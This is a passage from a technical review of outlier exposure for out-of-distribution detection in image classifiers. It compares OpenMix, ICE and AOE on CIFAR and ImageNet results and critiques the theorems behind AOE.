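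Exposure made mistakes harder to detect in all six cases, raising the share of mistakes accepted by 3.6 to 8.6 percentage points. For a classifier that makes 400 mistakes in 10,000 images, the largest increase means about 35 more accepted mistakes. AUROC fell by at most 2.1 points and hardly changed for two of the CIFAR-10 networks, which means much of the loss in detection was near the strict threshold.

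Zhu and colleagues found that exposure lowers confidence on correct predictions. An equal drop on all predictions would not matter, because it would leave their ranking unchanged. Their fuller explanation is that exposure packs the features of each class more tightly and moves the classes farther apart, which leaves more room between them for OOD images. But a misclassified image already lies near the wrong class, and the tighter packing makes it look more like a typical member of that class.

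The calibration gains that Hendrycks and colleagues found are consistent with this result because their test data included OOD images, on which low confidence is appropriate.

The remedy in *OpenMix* combines a reject class with blended images. If a share t of a blend comes from an in-distribution image with label y and the rest from an outlier, the target is

t · y + (1 − t) · reject

The share t is usually close to one half. At test time, the method uses only the probabilities of the known classes. The table shows results for a Wide ResNet, with the OOD figures averaged over six test sets.

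| Training | Mistakes accepted, CIFAR-10 | Mistakes accepted, CIFAR-100 | OOD accepted, CIFAR-10 | OOD accepted, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2 | 56.6 | 40.8 | 77.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 38.8 | 63.0 | 3.5 | 49.0 |
| OpenMix | 22.1 | 55.0 | 16.9 | 68.9 |

The method loses much of outlier exposure's advantage at detecting OOD inputs, and on CIFAR-100 it is only slightly better than ordinary training at detecting mistakes, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a unified detector of both.

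Both parts of the remedy are necessary. With a reject class but no blending, the CIFAR-10 network accepted 30.1% of its mistakes, the same as after ordinary training. With blending but a uniform target instead of the reject class, it accepted 49.7%. MixOE uses the same kind of target and improved detection of unseen birds and aircraft, so a method can improve detection of unfamiliar classes while making errors on familiar ones harder to find.

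The method also raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 75.6% to 88.3%, so training on outliers does not always harm generalisation. But blending may explain much of this gain. Blending pairs of in-distribution images, without outliers, raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 95.9% to 96.7%, and Zhu and colleagues did not include this outlier-free blending in their full comparison on corrupted images.

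### Conflict between the two losses

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the loss of accuracy to three problems.

One problem with outlier exposure has been called "contradictory gradient". In-distribution training raises only the correct class's logit, but the uniform target raises the logits of improbable classes, so it can strengthen evidence for classes that are not in the image. Some of this is unavoidable with a softmax, which depends only on differences between logits, so the low logits have to rise relative to the high ones to even out the probabilities.

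A second problem, "false likelihood", comes from the linear last layer. A logit measures how far the features lie on one side of a flat boundary, not how close they are to a class's typical features. An outlier far beyond the class can therefore get a higher logit than a real member of it.

"Distribution shift" here means that the features move during training. The uniform target pulls outlier features towards the space between classes. In a two-dimensional simulation, some of them passed through the in-distribution features on the way, so the classifier had to give opposite predictions for similar features.

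Their method, ICE, replaces each logit with a score based on the distance from the image's features z to a learned class centre m_k:

h_k(z) = −(z − m_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m_k)

The matrix Σ is also learned and sets how much each direction counts. The score is zero at the centre and falls with distance. Training pulls each in-distribution image towards its own centre and pushes each outlier away from the nearest centre, so outliers no longer have to move to the middle.

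Wu and colleagues compared ICE with ordinary exposure and with an energy loss, which acts on the overall size of the logits. They took outliers from Tiny Images and either fine-tuned an already trained CIFAR-10 classifier with them for ten epochs or trained a classifier with them from the start for 100 epochs. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 95.1% and an AUROC of 90.8%.

| Method | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, from the start | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, from the start |
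|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 95.2 | 94.9 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| Energy loss | 95.9 | 94.1 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| ICE | 96.0 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

Ordinary outlier exposure reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points when training used outliers from the start, while ICE increased it by 1.3 points. ICE also improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 76.0% to 77.7%.

One of their controls supports the explanation based on contradictory gradients. With a separate yes-or-no output for each class, training can lower every class's probability on an outlier at once. A network with these outputs reached 95.8% accuracy when trained with outliers from the start. Adding the distance-based layer to the energy loss did not improve accuracy, which was 94.0%. Wu and colleagues did not test that layer without outliers, so it is unclear how much of ICE's gain comes from the outliers and how much from pulling each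 class together.

### A softer target for outliers

*AOE* attributes the problem to the uniform target. A school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, but the uniform target trains the classifier to give both classes the same probability. AOE instead uses the model's own prediction as the target, softened by a learned temperature, which keeps some of the difference. If the classifier gives "truck" 70% and splits the rest evenly among nine other classes, a temperature of 2 gives a target of 34% for "truck" and about 7% for each of the others.

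The method keeps T between 1 and 10. One part of the loss moves the prediction towards the softened target, and another moves the softened target towards uniform. The best version trains T and the network's weights together, so it still pushes predictions towards uniform, but less strongly.

The argument for this method is based on the separation margin, the average confidence on in-distribution data minus the average confidence on outliers. For a given in-distribution confidence, uniform predictions on outliers produce the largest possible margin, because confidence over K classes can never be below 1/K, the confidence of a uniform prediction. *AOE* argues that a uniform target makes the margin smaller than it could be, but a softer target can help only by preserving confidence on in-distribution data or by working better on new kinds of OOD input.

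The first theorem does not overcome this objection. Let μ_in and μ_out be the average gaps between the two largest logits on in-distribution data and outliers, and let v be the variance of the outlier gap. The theorem states that

margin ≤ 1/(1 + e^(−μ_in)) − g − ½ g(1 − g)v + R

where g = 1/[1 + (K − 1)e^(−μ_out)] and R is a remainder. *AOE* interprets the term with v as a penalty for shrinking the outlier gap too far. However, the proof assumes that μ_out is at most log(K − 1), which means that g is at most 1/2. In that range, both g and g(1 − g) fall as the gap shrinks, so for a fixed variance the bound keeps improving until the gap is zero.

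The result is also only an upper bound, so it cannot show that uniform targets produce a small margin. The proof replaces one coefficient with a larger one, which is the wrong direction for the inequality, and moves the difference into R without bounding R.

The second theorem and its corollary compare the two targets over a single training step, applied directly to one outlier's logits. In the truck example, the step shrinks the gap by 0.67η with a uniform target and by 0.40η with a temperature of 2. Keeping the uniform target and reducing λ by 40% would have the same effect as that temperature. If training repeats the step at a fixed temperature above 1, the gap still shrinks until the prediction is uniform, but more slowly than with a uniform target. The proof leaves out the in-distribution loss and the features that outliers share with other images.

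According to a third theorem, a finite temperature produces better targets than an infinite one. The theorem assumes that an outlier's true relation to the classes is the model's own prediction plus a little noise. The best temperature is then close to 1, which leaves the prediction almost unchanged, so outlier training has almost nothing to correct.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. The table shows the percentage of out-of-distribution images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

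| In-distribution data | Near, exposure | Near, AOE | Far, exposure | Far, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 17.4 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7 | 30.1 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 35.2 | 33.1 |

Most of the large gain on CIFAR-100 came from house numbers, where the share of images accepted fell from 51.8% to 24.7%. On the other three far datasets, it fell by 1.6 to 3.8 points. With a Wide ResNet in place of ResNet-18, the average gain on far data was only 1.3 points.

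A control with random soft labels also raises doubts about the explanation. These labels are unrelated to an outlier's resemblance to any class, yet they reduced the share of far images accepted on CIFAR-100 to 50.2%, an improvement about half as large as AOE's. They did not help with far images on CIFAR-10. *AOE* acknowledges that its targets approach uniform when outliers are unlike all the known classes, which removes most of the method's advantage.

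### What the costs depend on

The direct push on the logits is proportional to λ. In the foggy truck example, reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.05 would raise the ideal classifier's confidence from 0.25 to 0.70. Detection results may give little guidance on the best value, since *AOE* reports comparable detection on CIFAR-100 whether λ is fixed at 0.5, fixed at 1, or raised gradually during training. To see the drawbacks of exposure, a researcher choosing λ would need to measure ordinary accuracy, accuracy on corrupted validation images, and the number of accepted mistakes.

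The outlier source determines which features the network learns to treat as signs of an outlier. Images of known classes in the outlier pool harm the model directly, and a source that shares its camera, format or processing with future in-distribution data can also harm it. The STL-10 result may be an example.

Fine-tuning with outliers harms ordinary accuracy less than training with them from the start, but detection is slightly weaker. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned with a tenth of the initial learning rate they used for training from the start, which limited how much the outliers could change the features. Li and colleagues trained with outliers from the start, so their experiment does not show whether fine-tuning would also protect accuracy on shifted images.
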